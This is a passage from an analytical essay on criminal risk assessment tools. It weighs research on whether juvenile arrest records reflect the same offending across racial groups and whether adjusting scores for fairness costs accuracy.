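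Mayson reports that two developers, working with different data, also found that past misdemeanor convictions predicted serious arrests less well for people of color than for white people. But simple checklists can't easily vary an item's weight by race, and the general consensus is that using race as an input would be unconstitutional, so dropping the item may be the practical remedy. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing left past arrests out of a sentencing tool it designed, and accepted a less accurate model as a result. Mayson's own example is therefore a reason to drop some items, even if doing so can't close the whole gap.

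### Which risks should count

Mayson wants lawmakers to decide which risks are serious enough to justify restricting someone's freedom. She thinks "any arrest" fails that test because the average arrest is for something minor, and because police arrest people of different races at different rates for the same conduct. She would rather have tools predict violent crime, though she concedes the category is vague. Lawmakers would have to decide whether it includes burglary, a bar fight or drunk driving.

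They would also need data that measure the chosen risk without racial distortion. Mayson separates two possible causes of a racial gap in arrests. If the groups offend at the same rate but police arrest one more often, the data are distorted, and courts should not use them to detain anyone. If the groups offend at different rates, the predictions will be unequal but may still be informative. She takes no position on which cause explains the gap in arrests for violent crime, a measure that may also be distorted.

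Violent crime is also hard to predict because few people commit it while on release. Robinson and Koepke (2019), in *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, report that even among people with the highest predicted risk of a violent arrest, only about 8 percent had one within roughly six months. A judge who detained 100 such people would hold about 92 who would not have been arrested for violence in that time. Pennsylvania's commission concluded in 2018 that it could not predict violence well enough to justify giving judges the scores. Mayson thinks officials who cannot predict violence well enough should do without a prediction rather than predict something easier, such as any arrest.

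### Support instead of detention

Mayson also proposes changing how courts respond to a high score. She distinguishes risk from blame. A person can be risky because of circumstances he didn't choose, so a risk score alone can't justify punishing him. Unless he poses an acute threat, she would have the court ask what he needs to stay out of trouble, such as housing, drug treatment or help restoring a driver's license.

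This would change the consequences of counting a juvenile arrest. If the arrest at 14 pushes the 20-year-old above the cut-off and the county responds with reminders and a ride to court, a mistaken "high risk" label does him little harm. Black defendants would still get that label more often, but they would get help as a result.

Mayson's main example is a federal reentry court in Philadelphia that accepts people leaving prison with a medium to high risk of violent crime. Judges there ask participants how the court can help, and volunteers assist with jobs, training and old traffic fines. Over eleven years, 15 percent of participants were rearrested or had their release revoked, compared with 35.8 percent of similar people who did not take part. The comparison comes from the program's own annual report, and the people who joined may have been more motivated than those who didn't. (Mayson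 volunteered there as a law clerk.)

In New York City's pretrial Supervised Release program, social workers refer defendants to voluntary services and remind them of court dates. In one quarter of 2018, between 85 and 92 percent of participants appeared in court, depending on the borough, and at least 90 percent in each borough avoided a felony rearrest. These figures have no comparison group, so they don't show how much the program helped.

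Mayson acknowledges that there is little evidence on what reduces an individual's risk. She also warns that offers of help can disappear in practice. Under a policing strategy called focused deterrence, for example, police are supposed to offer social support to people likely to be involved in violence while threatening them with harsher punishment for new offenses, but she writes that the support tends to get lost.

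### Organizations that reject the tools

Many civil rights organizations want courts to stop using pretrial risk tools. *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a statement from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights with 119 signers, urges states and counties to end secured money bail and release most defendants without scoring them. Where officials keep a tool, the signers say it should never recommend detention, and they suggest it need not predict arrests.

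Robinson and Koepke, of the research group Upturn, explain why many advocates reject even well-calibrated tools. Like Mayson, they doubt that an arrest means the same thing for Black and white people. They cite New York City, which was rebuilding its pretrial tool with data from 2009 to 2015, although courts had found its police practices unconstitutional for part of that period. Many advocates also fear that counties will put their energy into installing tools rather than making changes that would release more people.

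The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had published the manual for Colorado's CPAT, previously supported reforms that included risk tools, according to *Pretrial Justice Institute shifts position on pretrial RATs*. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (February 7, 2020) reversed that position, concluding that the tools perpetuate structural racism and could no longer be part of the solution. The reversal covered the CPAT, which gives heavy weight to an early first arrest. The institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) adds that the tools can't accurately predict flight or violent crime.

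These organizations do not appear to have changed their positions since, although an old page left online is weaker evidence of a current position than a new statement would be. The Leadership Conference's statement was still online in July 2026, and the institute's page was online in December 2025. The Bail Project's *On Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*, which opposes using algorithms to help decide on pretrial detention, was online in April 2026.

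Not all reformers agree with them. NAPD's *Statement on Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019), a joint statement by public defenders, accepts that tools can sometimes help replace money bail. It would leave the choice to local defenders and affected communities. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2022) responded to the organizations that had reversed their position.

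### Adjusting the scores

Another option is to keep the tool but adjust its output, for example by requiring it to label the same share of each racial group high risk. Mayson objects that nobody knows how distorted the arrest data are, or therefore how large the adjustment should be. The adjustment may also require different cut-offs by race, so that two people with the same risk get different labels.

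When Berk adjusted his juvenile justice data to equalize predictions of violent rearrest across racial groups, the resulting tool missed 92 percent of violent rearrests among white youths and 98 percent among Black youths. Mayson points out that most violent crime involves people of the same race, so to the extent that the arrests reflect real crimes, the missed crimes would mostly have harmed Black victims.

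Cofone and Khern-am-nuai defend adjustment, using ProPublica's file of COMPAS scores from Broward County. They first used three methods to estimate how much race affects a score when other traits are equal. One gave extra weight to people with traits that were rare in their racial group, so that the groups resembled each other. Another matched each Black defendant with similar people of other races and discarded the rest. The third, a causal forest, used many decision trees to sort people into similar groups and compared scores within each group. By these methods, Black people's scores were 12 to 19 percent higher than those of otherwise similar people.

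The 12 to 19 percent gap is weak evidence that COMPAS treats people with the same record differently, because the study may not have controlled for criminal history. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they did, but their list of variables contains no prior arrests or convictions. It includes age, sex, marital status, legal status and the recommended level of supervision, which may itself depend on the score. If they left out criminal history, some of the gap would arise because COMPAS counts past arrests, including juvenile ones, and Black defendants have more of them. By the same methods, married people score 31 to 33 percent lower than similar unmarried people, which might also reflect shorter records.

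Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also found that a standard statistical model widened the racial gap in risk scores. In the original file, Black people were 2.1 times as likely as others to have a high-risk score. A model trained on that file labeled Black people high risk 2.7 times as often as others. The researchers attribute this to the model being optimized for accuracy, which leads it to use traits that correlate with being Black.

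A yes-or-no label can have this effect even when the model has no information about race. Suppose 60 percent of people with a juvenile arrest have high scores, compared with 30 percent of everyone else. If 50 percent of group B and 20 percent of group A have such an arrest, then 45 percent of group B and 36 percent of group A have high scores. A model that picks the more likely label for each person will flag everyone with a juvenile arrest and nobody else, which is 50 percent of group B and 20 percent of group A. Group B's rate of high scores is 1.25 times group A's, but its rate of being flagged is 2.5 times group A's. The cut-off causes this kind of amplification, and a county could avoid it by reporting probabilities instead of labels.

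### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai mainly argue that an adjusted tool may look less accurate only because researchers judge its accuracy by rearrests. If arrests overstate Black people's offending, an adjustment that lowers their scores could make the tool worse at predicting arrests but no worse at predicting crime.

They tested a model that labels equal shares of Black and other people high risk, using records of who was rearrested within two years. (The article defines "false positive" in two opposite ways. These figures follow the definition in its conclusion, which also fits the rearrest rates.)

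| | Black people, standard model | Black people, adjusted model | Others, standard model | Others, adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, rearrested | 155 | 12 | 55 | 8 |
| High risk, not rearrested | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Not high risk, rearrested | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |
| Not high risk, not rearrested | 296 | 357 | 417 | 443 |

The adjusted model equalized the groups by labeling about 98 percent of each group low risk. It wrongly flagged almost nobody, but it missed 421 of the 441 people who were rearrested. Relying on it would be little different from having no tool, so the result is weak evidence about whether a useful tool can be made fair without making it much less useful.

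A different adjustment, aimed at equal error rates, supports their case better. The number of correct predictions barely changed, from 463 to 461 of 621 Black people and from 489 to 483 of 623 others. Among people who were not rearrested, the share wrongly flagged fell from 27 to 8 percent for Black people and from 10 to 3 percent for others. But the model missed 261 people who were rearrested, up from 151. Raising the cut-off for everyone might have had a similar effect.

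Whether those extra misses matter depends partly on how much of the gap in arrests reflects a real difference in offending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. The evidence they cite is strong for drug offenses. By one estimate, Black people account for 12.5 percent of illegal drug users but 29 percent of drug arrests.

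Their claim is much less secure for violent crime. The National Academies' 2023 report found racial differences in serious offending as well as in policing, and Mayson cites the researchers Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, who attribute the gap in violent arrests to offending rather than enforcement. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai themselves cite figures showing that Black people made up 39 percent of those convicted of violent felonies in state courts in 2006, about three times their share of the population. They note that convictions may be biased too, but the bias would have to be very large to explain the whole difference.

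Their argument can hold even if the groups offend at different rates, as long as an adjustment removes no more of the gap than biased arrests created. They accept that an adjustment could overcorrect. In their follow-up data, police rearrested 42 percent of Black people and 29 percent of others. If biased policing produced all 13 points of that gap, labeling equal shares of each group high-risk would be about right. If it produced half, equal shares would go too far, and the tool would understate the real risk of the group that offended more. Since nobody knows the true figure, a county can't tell from arrest data alone whether its adjustment overcorrects.

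### The predictions judges make without a score

Mayson objects to abolishing risk tools because judges would still predict who is dangerous. They would probably consider the same criminal history, often without recording how much it mattered. Researchers can test a published checklist for racial disparities, but a judge may not know why a defendant seemed risky. Mayson cites a 2016 review of probation and parole tools, which concludes, as Child Trends does, that structured assessments predict better than unaided judgment.

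She doesn't consider the evidence conclusive. In one study, untrained people predicted recidivism nearly as well as COMPAS. Judges also keep their discretion when they use a tool. After Kentucky required judges to consider pretrial scores, judges in rural, largely white counties responded differently from judges in cities, and white defendants benefited more.

According to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the use of risk scores at sentencing in Virginia and found that judges gave defendants under 23 sentences almost 30 percent shorter than those of older defendants with the same risk. If judges had followed the tool strictly, young people's sentences would have been longer relative to everyone else's. But judges' discretion also added a racial gap, because they gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 percent longer than those of white defendants with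 the same score.

Opponents of the tools reply that courts can make fewer predictions of any kind. Robinson and Koepke describe a system where simple rules automatically release most defendants and judges can consider detention for only a small group. The Leadership Conference would require a prompt hearing with a defense lawyer, clear and convincing evidence from the prosecution, and a right to appeal. Under such rules, the 20-year-old accused of shoplifting would probably go home without anyone looking up his arrest at 14. The 19-year-old accused of armed robbery might face a hearing where the prosecutor could raise his three juvenile robberies. The judge would still have to predict what the defendant might do, but his lawyer could challenge the evidence, and an appeals court could review the decision.

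## Whether the same record reflects the same conduct

The disagreement over juvenile records begins with the factual question of whether Black and white defendants with the same juvenile record have usually committed the same offenses. Giving them equal points in a risk tool relies on the assumption that they have. Mayson doubted this because of her work as a public defender.

Equal records can hide unequal conduct if police arrest one group more readily, because each of that group's arrests then stands for fewer offenses.

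People with the same record can also differ in conduct when policing is equal. Suppose everyone in group A steals 20 times, everyone in group B steals 10 times, and each theft carries the same chance of arrest. Some people in each group will be arrested exactly once, and those in group A will have stolen twice as often as those in group B. Such a difference therefore doesn't prove that policing is biased, but whatever the cause, a tool that gives both people the same points scores their past conduct as equal when it was not.

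*Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (Neil and Zanger-Tishler, 2024), a review of the research, found that most studies testing risk tools for racial bias treat arrests as an unbiased measure of crime. Few researchers had tried to measure how much skewed arrest records bias the scores.

### Which California arrests become records

Whether an arrest becomes a lasting record depends largely on whether police book the youth. Raphael and Rozo studied about 1.27 million juvenile arrests by 708 California agencies between 2001 and 2012. Police booked 50 percent of the Black youths they arrested, 39 percent of Hispanic youths and 33 percent of white youths.

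Part of the gap arose because police arrested Black youths for more serious offenses. Felonies made up 38 percent of Black youths' arrests and 25 percent of white youths' arrests. Black youths were also more likely to have an earlier booking. Raphael and Rozo used regressions to compare youths who were alike in more and more ways:

| Youths compared | Black-white gap in booking |
|---|---|
| All arrested youths | 16.3 points |
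| Same age and sex | 16.4 points |
| Same charge as well | 9.2 points |
| Same arrest history and arresting agency as well | 3.9 points |

(The regressions start from 16.3 points rather than 16.8.)

The charge and the youth's history account for about half of the gap. About a quarter of it remains among youths arrested by the same agency. Agencies matter because their booking rates differ so much. In 2012, a quarter of agencies booked fewer than 19 percent of the juveniles they arrested, and another quarter more than 55 percent. Black and white youths mostly dealt with different agencies, and the agencies that arrested many Black youths tended to book youths of every race more often.

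Adjusting for the agency makes sense when testing whether officers treat youths differently by race, but less so when testing whether two records reflect the same conduct. If a strict department books one boy for a theft and a lenient department cites another for an identical theft, only the first boy has a record, even if neither department favors any race. The gap of eight or nine points that remains before adjusting for the agency is therefore more relevant to a risk tool.

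The Hispanic-white gap of about six points came mostly from these differences between agencies. Charges and arrest history explained none of it, and the gap was only 1.6 points among youths arrested by the same agency.

The remaining four percentage points of the Black-white gap could reflect unequal treatment or details of the offense that the charge doesn't capture. To investigate, Raphael and Rozo compared cases in which officers have more or less discretion, which shrinks once a suspect turns 18. For felony drug offenses, the booking rate for white suspects jumped by nearly 30 points at 18. The jump for Black suspects was 14 or 15 points smaller, so the racial gap narrowed. The gap was also widest for offenses that police booked about half the time.

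Raphael and Rozo consider these patterns suggestive rather than decisive. Another reason for caution is that, even if officers had no racial bias, the gap could be widest where police book about half of suspects. Suppose Black youths' offenses were somewhat more serious in ways the charge didn't show, enough to multiply the odds of booking by 1.5. For an offense where police book 50 percent of white youths, they would book 60 percent of Black youths, a gap of 10 points. Where they book 90 percent of white youths, they would book 93 percent of Black youths, a gap of three points.

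### How one booking leads to another

An early booking can also affect how police handle later arrests. To measure this, Raphael and Rozo studied people whom California police arrested at least twice between their 17th and 19th birthdays. Police are much more likely to book someone first arrested a week after turning 18 than someone first arrested a week before, though the two should otherwise be similar. If police also book those first arrested after 18 more often at their second arrest, the earlier booking is a likely cause.

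After adjusting for charges, agencies and other traits, researchers estimated that a prior booking raised the chance of being booked at the next arrest by about 11 percentage points, with an effect of about 15 points for misdemeanors and 4 for felonies. One possible explanation is that California officers can look up a suspect's criminal history from the patrol car, and a past booking may lead them to handle a minor offense more formally. If so, two youths could commit the same two offenses, and one could be booked both times while the other is never booked.

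The estimate depends on how similar people arrested just before turning 18 are to those arrested just after. Some charges, such as truancy, exist only for minors, and without adjusting for charges the estimate is 24 points rather than 11. Recorded arrests also fell in the days before the 18th birthday and jumped afterward. Officers may have been releasing some 17-year-olds without recording an arrest, which would make the two groups less alike. In the journal version of their study, Raphael and Rozo report that a prior booking makes a later arrest more likely.

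### How much booking adds to the gap in records

The California data also allow an estimate of how many young people acquire a record, which national arrest rates don't provide. The figures cover people born between 1990 and 1993:

| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded arrest between ages 11 and 17 | 62% | 28% | 20% |
| At least one booked arrest | 34% | 13% | 8% |

These figures may be somewhat high. Raphael and Rozo matched arrests by name and birth date, so a misspelled name could cause one person to be counted as two. The estimated shares of youths booked also come from a simple simulation, which slightly overstated the actual share of arrested youths with a booking.

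Police booking decisions explain only part of the racial gap in records. If police had booked Black youths at the same rates as white youths, the share of Black youths with a booked arrest would have fallen from 34 to 24 percent. That would close 10 points of the 26-point gap, or 38 percent. The 2016 draft gives the reduction in the gap as half in one place and at most 42 percent in another, and the abstract of the 2019 journal version gives no figure.

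The 38 percent figure is an upper limit on what unequal treatment at booking could explain, because some of the difference in booking reflects more serious charges. Removing only the part of the booking difference that charges and agencies don't explain would close about 8 percent of the gap. Most of the gap already exists at arrest, since Black youths were about three times as likely as white youths to have any recorded arrest.

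### Offending behind equal numbers of arrests

Researchers can measure conduct separately from arrests by asking people in confidence what they have done. Grunwald (2024), in *Racial Bias in Criminal Records*, compared such answers with official arrest records from Pathways to Desistance, a study of young people whom courts had found guilty of serious offenses. He estimated that Black subjects had committed 53 percent fewer property offenses, 30 percent fewer violent offenses, 23 percent fewer drug offenses and 56 percent fewer offenses of driving under the influence than white subjects with the same number of arrests. For Hispanic subjects, the estimates were 19 percent fewer drug offenses and 46 percent fewer offenses of driving under the influence.

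Black subjects had committed fewer than half as many property offenses as white subjects with equally long arrest records, so a tool that used those records to measure past property offenses would badly misjudge one group or the other.

The Pathways sample is unusual, however. It included 1,354 youths, 700 from Philadelphia and 654 from Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix. They were 14 to 17 when they committed the offense that brought them into the study, usually a felony. According to *Psychosocial maturity and institutional confinement from ages 15–22*, which used the same data, the participation rate at enrollment was 67 percent. Interviewers followed the youths for seven years, and 84 to 93 percent took part in each round.

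Because a court had found everyone in the sample guilty, the results may not apply to a 20-year-old whose only arrest was for shoplifting at 14. If courts found Black youths guilty after fewer offenses, Black subjects would have entered the sample with shorter histories of offending, which could affect the comparison. Philadelphia also has a much larger Black population than Phoenix, so a comparison by race that didn't adjust for city would partly reflect differences between the two police forces.

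Padgaonkar, Baker and colleagues, in *Exploring Disproportionate Minority Contact in the Juvenile Justice System*, studied youths closer to the shoplifting case. They interviewed boys aged 13 to 17 within six weeks of a first arrest for a mid-level, nonfelony offense such as theft, vandalism or a simple assault. The boys came from Philadelphia, Orange County in California and Jefferson Parish in Louisiana. Each boy said which of 24 kinds of offenses he had ever committed.

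Among boys who admitted any earlier offense, Black boys reported about 26 percent fewer kinds of offenses than white boys, after adjusting for age, site, parents' education and neighborhood conditions. There was no clear racial difference in violent offenses, so more violent behavior does not explain why Black boys were arrested after committing fewer kinds of offenses.

The survey counted the kinds of offenses each boy had committed rather than how often he committed them, so a boy who had shoplifted once and a boy who had shoplifted 50 times would give the same answer about shoplifting. The 26 percent figure is also adjusted to compare Black and white boys from similar neighborhoods, but a risk tool gives a first arrest the same points whatever the neighborhood. Among all boys with one arrest, the racial difference could be larger or smaller.

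Where a boy lived mattered even more than his race. Boys in Philadelphia reported about 40 percent fewer kinds of offenses before their first arrest than otherwise similar boys in Orange County. As with booking in California, the conduct behind a record seems to depend heavily on which police force made it.

Padgaonkar and colleagues then followed the boys for a year. Black boys had 71 percent higher odds of another arrest than white boys who reported similar offending during that year, though the data are consistent with anything from 4 to 183 percent higher. The boys didn't say exactly when they committed each offense, so some of the offenses may have come after the new arrest.

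### Whether people report their crimes truthfully

These comparisons would be misleading if Black youths hid more of their offenses than white youths did. Black youths might have more reason to fear that the police will see their answers. According to *Labeling and intergenerational transmission of crime*, people are also less willing to admit sexual offenses and fraud and more likely to exaggerate violence.

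It is possible to work out how much extra concealment would erase Grunwald's results. Suppose white subjects admitted 80 percent of their offenses, and Black and white subjects with equal arrests had really committed the same number. Black subjects would then have to be admitting the following shares:

| Offense | Reported by Black subjects for every 100 by white subjects | Share Black subjects would have to admit |
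|---|---|---|
| Property | 47 | 38% |
| Violent | 70 | 56% |
| Drug | 77 | 62% |
| Driving under the influence | 44 | 35% |

If white subjects admitted four-fifths of their property offenses, Black subjects would have to admit fewer than half of theirs for underreporting to explain the difference. That seems unlikely, but underreporting could more easily explain the smaller differences for violent and drug offenses.

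Grunwald also tested whether racial groups differed in how fully they reported their offenses. He found relatively little evidence of differences that would inflate his estimates, except possibly for drug trafficking, which had the smallest of the four estimates.

Over seven years, the Pathways youths' own accounts of their arrests agreed moderately well with official records, and about equally well for each racial group. This is further evidence that they answered honestly, but it is weaker evidence that they reported crimes the police hadn't linked to them, since a youth may admit a known arrest and still conceal an unsolved burglary.

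The boys in the study by Padgaonkar and colleagues typed their answers to sensitive questions themselves, and a federal privacy certificate prevented courts from obtaining the data. Only 63 of them claimed to have committed no earlier offense, and Black boys were not clearly more likely than white boys to do so. Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether the accuracy of self-reports varies by race. Holloway, Irgens and colleagues (2024), in *Youth recidivism*, note that few researchers have compared young people's delinquent behavior with both official and self-reported legal contact.

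Over the seven years of the Pathways study, the share of subjects with an official arrest did not differ by race. By contrast, studies of official records consistently find higher levels of offending among Black people than white people, as Piquero and Brame (2008) note in *Assessing the Race-Crime and Ethnicity-Crime Relationship*. The Pathways result is consistent with Grunwald's finding that Black subjects' arrests stood for fewer offenses than white subjects' arrests. That would follow if Black subjects offended less but were just as likely to have an arrest.

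### Violent crimes that police know about

For violent crime, researchers can start with offenses that victims reported instead of asking offenders. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, used police data on nearly 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The researchers checked how often police made an arrest. Dividing one by these rates gives the number of known offenses behind each arrest:

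| Offense | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Known offenses per arrest, white | Known offenses per arrest, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 1.8 | 2.3 |

For robbery and assault, police were more likely to arrest white offenders than Black ones. There was one arrest for about every five known robberies by Black offenders, compared with one for fewer than three by white offenders. On these figures, equal records of arrests for violent crimes would understate Black people's offending relative to white people's, the opposite of what Grunwald found.

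Much of the difference comes from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, compared with 54 percent in the Nashville area. Within each place, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and 5 percent of those by white offenders, which lowered the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders.

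Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons why police in places with many Black offenders make fewer arrests for robbery and assault. Police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data don't show which is right. Both explanations are compatible with heavy enforcement of minor offenses in the same places, since police can readily arrest teenagers for small thefts and still fail to solve most robberies.

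When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for details such as weapons, injuries and the type of police agency, the racial difference in arrests nearly disappeared for assault. For robbery, white offenders still had about 27 percent higher odds of arrest than Black offenders. White offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was white, but this difference was weaker or reversed when the victim was Black. Because the results varied with the cases examined, the researchers warn against treating any of these estimates as the effect of race.

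The data also leave out crimes that the police never learned of, and some agencies may not have reported incidents that ended without an arrest. Most Hispanic offenders count as white. The incidents involve offenders of all ages, so the arrest rates for juveniles could differ.

Grunwald and Fogliato's team probably measured different kinds of violence. Self-report surveys include many acts that nobody reports to the police. In the survey of boys after a first arrest, fights accounted for most of the variation in violent offending. Black subjects could have been in fewer fights than white subjects with the same number of arrests, even if police solved fewer of the robberies that Black people committed.

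### Surveys of young people in general

Most young people never appear before a court, and studies of the wider population give less consistent results than Pathways does. *Perpetuating Disadvantage* (Houlihan, 2024) used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997 to compare arrests, convictions and incarceration among people who reported similar delinquency. The evidence of racial and ethnic disadvantage was mixed, but more consistent for race than for Hispanic ethnicity. Where there was a gap, differences in socioeconomic status and individual risk factors explained much of it.

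Even if income explains the racial gap in arrests, the records aren't equivalent. Suppose police arrest poor youths more readily than affluent ones for the same conduct, and Black youths are more likely to be poor. Black youths would then have more arrests for the same conduct. Despite the mixed results, Houlihan concludes that criminal records are imperfect substitutes for past offending.

Brown, Mears and Siennick (2025), in *Examining the Effects of Suspect Race on Police First Contact and Arrest*, found less sign of disadvantage. They used Add Health, a national survey that first interviewed students in grades 7 to 12 in 1994 and 1995 and later asked about their contacts with police. They matched 1,881 Black respondents with 1,881 white respondents who had reported similar delinquency, family ties and neighborhoods. Black respondents were less likely to report being stopped and questioned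 by police for the first time. Among the 248 matched respondents who had been stopped, arrests did not clearly differ by race.

These findings are limited evidence about juvenile records. Only 248 people had been stopped, too few to rule out a moderate difference in arrests. The researchers also left out anyone whom police had stopped before the first interview or more than once by the later one. If police stopped Black youths earlier and more often, these exclusions would have removed many of the Black respondents with the most police contact. When the researchers put people with repeated contacts back in, Black respondents were no longer less likely to report a stop, but there was no sign that they were more likely to report one.

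Researchers have also reached a different conclusion from the same survey by analyzing arrests generally rather than first contacts. After adjustment for criminal behavior and other traits, Black respondents had 92 percent higher odds of arrest than white respondents. Police contact did not differ by race, so the gap appeared at the decision to arrest. The two analyses differ in whom they include, so neither disproves the other.

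*Racial Disparity in Police Contacts* reports on a smaller survey of 331 eighth graders, in which Black students were almost twice as likely as white students to report a police contact. Black students also reported more property crime, but not more violent crime, so some of the gap in contact may reflect conduct. Part of the gap was associated with school discipline, and schools that punish more students may also bring more of them to the attention of police.

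### Which offenses have the strongest evidence

The evidence that equal records reflect different conduct is strongest for offenses that police discover themselves. Few victims report drug possession or drunk driving, so arrests depend on whom officers stop and search. The racial gap in marijuana arrests, despite similar rates of use, fits this pattern. Grunwald's results for drugs and driving also support this conclusion, although they come from one unusual sample and his test left some doubt about drug trafficking. In the California booking data, police also booked Black youths for drug felonies about 19 percentage points more often than white youths with similar charges and histories, a gap that fell to about five points within the same agency.

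The evidence on theft and other property crimes is also fairly good. Differences in honesty can't easily explain a gap as large as Grunwald's 53 percent, and the boys interviewed after a first arrest showed a smaller gap in offending of all kinds. California police were about 16 percentage points more likely to book Black youths for property felonies than white youths with similar charges and histories. The eighth graders' answers don't undermine this, because Black youths could commit more property crime on average and still have more arrests per offense.

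For serious violence, however, there is little reason to think that a Black defendant's record generally exaggerates what he has done compared with a white defendant's. Grunwald did find fewer violent offenses among Black subjects than among white subjects with the same number of arrests. But Padgaonkar and colleagues found no clear difference before a first arrest, and police data from 16 states suggest that Black offenders are, if anything, less likely to be arrested for robbery and assault. The racial makeup of violent offenders, as victims describe them in surveys, also roughly matches that of the people police arrest.

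A tool that adds a point for any juvenile arrest is therefore harder to justify than one that counts only serious violence. The 20-year-old's shoplifting arrest probably reflects less offending if he is Black than if he is white. The same inference does not apply to the 19-year-old's three robbery adjudications. But most of this research compares arrests, and adjudications involve further decisions by prosecutors and judges. Houlihan did examine convictions, and those results were also mixed.

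## Whether a juvenile record predicts crime or only arrest

Police are more likely to arrest an adult who has a juvenile record than one who doesn't. A risk tool can use that pattern without anyone knowing its cause, but the cause affects whether a court should rely on it.

The 20-year-old whom police arrested at 14 over a pair of headphones may still be stealing. If so, his juvenile record predicts both crime and arrest, and the item works as the county intends.

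A man with a juvenile record may still live in a heavily patrolled neighborhood. His record would then predict another arrest even if he steals no more than a man across town who has no record, and his risk score would partly reflect where he lives.

A boy's arrest at 14 may also make later arrests more likely. He may fall behind at school, make friends who steal, and commit more crimes as a result. His record would then be a sound predictor of crime, though partly of crime that the arrest had caused, and the natural remedy would be to arrest fewer 14-year-olds. Or officers may watch him more closely after the first arrest, which would make another more likely whatever he did. That would be a reason for a risk tool to give juvenile arrests fewer points or none.

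### Early arrest and later offending

Separating these explanations requires a measure of offending that doesn't come from the police. *Does Early Adolescent Arrest Alter the Developmental Course of Offending* (Bersani, Jacobsen and Doherty, 2022) used confidential answers from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997, covering 14 rounds of interviews over 15 years. Interviewers asked about six kinds of offenses, including theft, vandalism, assault and selling drugs. The sample was 1,293 people aged 12 to 14 at the start, 309 of whom reported an arrest at 14 or younger.

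Youths with an early arrest had about three times the odds of later offending as youths without one, before the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups. This is good evidence that an early arrest predicts crime, not just further arrests. A risk tool can predict accurately from a reliable association alone, so this unadjusted comparison is more relevant to its accuracy than any estimate of what the arrest caused.

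To estimate the effect of the arrest itself, Bersani and colleagues compared youths who had been similar at the first interview. They used 42 traits, such as past delinquency, gang membership, school suspensions, family income and gunfire in the neighborhood, to estimate each youth's chance of an early arrest. They then gave more weight to unarrested youths whose chances were close to those of the arrested ones. The association shrank by more than half, but it didn't disappear:

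| Later offending among youths with an early arrest | After matching | After also adjusting for later arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of any offending | 56% higher | 45% higher |
| Number of offenses | 96% higher | 66% higher |
| Number of kinds of offenses | 30% higher | 25% higher |

Some of what remains may not be an effect of arrest. The matching used traits from the 1997 interview, but some arrests came as late as 1999. If a boy began stealing often in 1998 and police arrested him for it, the matching would pair him with boys who had looked similar a year earlier but never started stealing often. The sample is also unusual. From 2005, only a random tenth of respondents and those who had reported an arrest since about 2000 received the survey's questions about offending. As a result, 60 percent of the sample had reported a delinquent act at the start, compared with 41 percent of everyone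 their age in the survey.

Offending declined with age in both groups, and hardly anyone reported any by their mid- to late twenties. An arrest at 14 therefore seems to predict offending for perhaps a decade. This supports letting juvenile records lapse, such as through the five-year limit in the federal guidelines. It is harder to reconcile with the Ohio pretrial tool, which can give a 40-year-old a point for an arrest at 15.

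### Police contact and later arrest

Even if an early arrest leads to more offending, it may also draw police attention unrelated to offending. McGlynn-Wright, Crutchfield and colleagues studied this in *The Usual, Racialized, Suspects* by interviewing 331 Black and white eighth graders in Seattle, then interviewing them again at about age 20. They counted any trouble with the police by eighth grade, including stops that didn't end in an arrest.

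Among Black students, those with early contact had about 11 times the odds of reporting an arrest in the past year at age 20, compared with those without it. The researchers had adjusted for income, sex, age, an arrest by tenth grade, and illegal behavior in eighth grade and at 20. Among white students, early contact had no clear link with later arrest. (The article's abstract describes the 11-fold difference as one between Black and white respondents, but its tables compare Black respondents with each other.)

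The study is too small to establish the size of the difference. Only 26 people with complete data reported an arrest at 20, about 17 of them Black and nine white. Given the standard errors, the true figure for Black students could be anywhere from about 3 to 46 times the odds. For white students, the data are consistent with a reduction, no effect, or an eightfold increase. The adjustment for behavior is also crude, because it used only whether a student had done something illegal, so one who had once shoplifted counted the same as one who regularly broke into houses.

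Still, the pattern fits closer police attention better than worse behavior. At 20, 53 percent of the white respondents and 32 percent of the Black respondents reported doing something illegal in the past year, mainly because more of the white respondents used drugs. But 6 percent of the white respondents and 15 percent of the Black respondents reported an arrest. In the whole sample, adjusting for behavior at 20 only lowered the odds ratio between early contact and later arrest from 5.2 to 4.7. McGlynn-Wright and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Liberman, Kirk and Kim, which found that police were more likely to arrest youths who had been arrested before, and that differences in offending didn't explain this.

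In the national survey, Bersani and colleagues found no significant difference between white and nonwhite youths in how much more they offended after an early arrest. In Seattle, too, early contact was associated with more illegal behavior at 20, and the association didn't differ clearly by race. The racial difference appeared only in later arrests. If larger studies confirm this, a juvenile arrest would predict further crime about equally well for both groups but would predict further arrests better for Black people. A tool built on arrests would then give a juvenile arrest too much weight for Black people.

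### When a tool predicts crime better without an item

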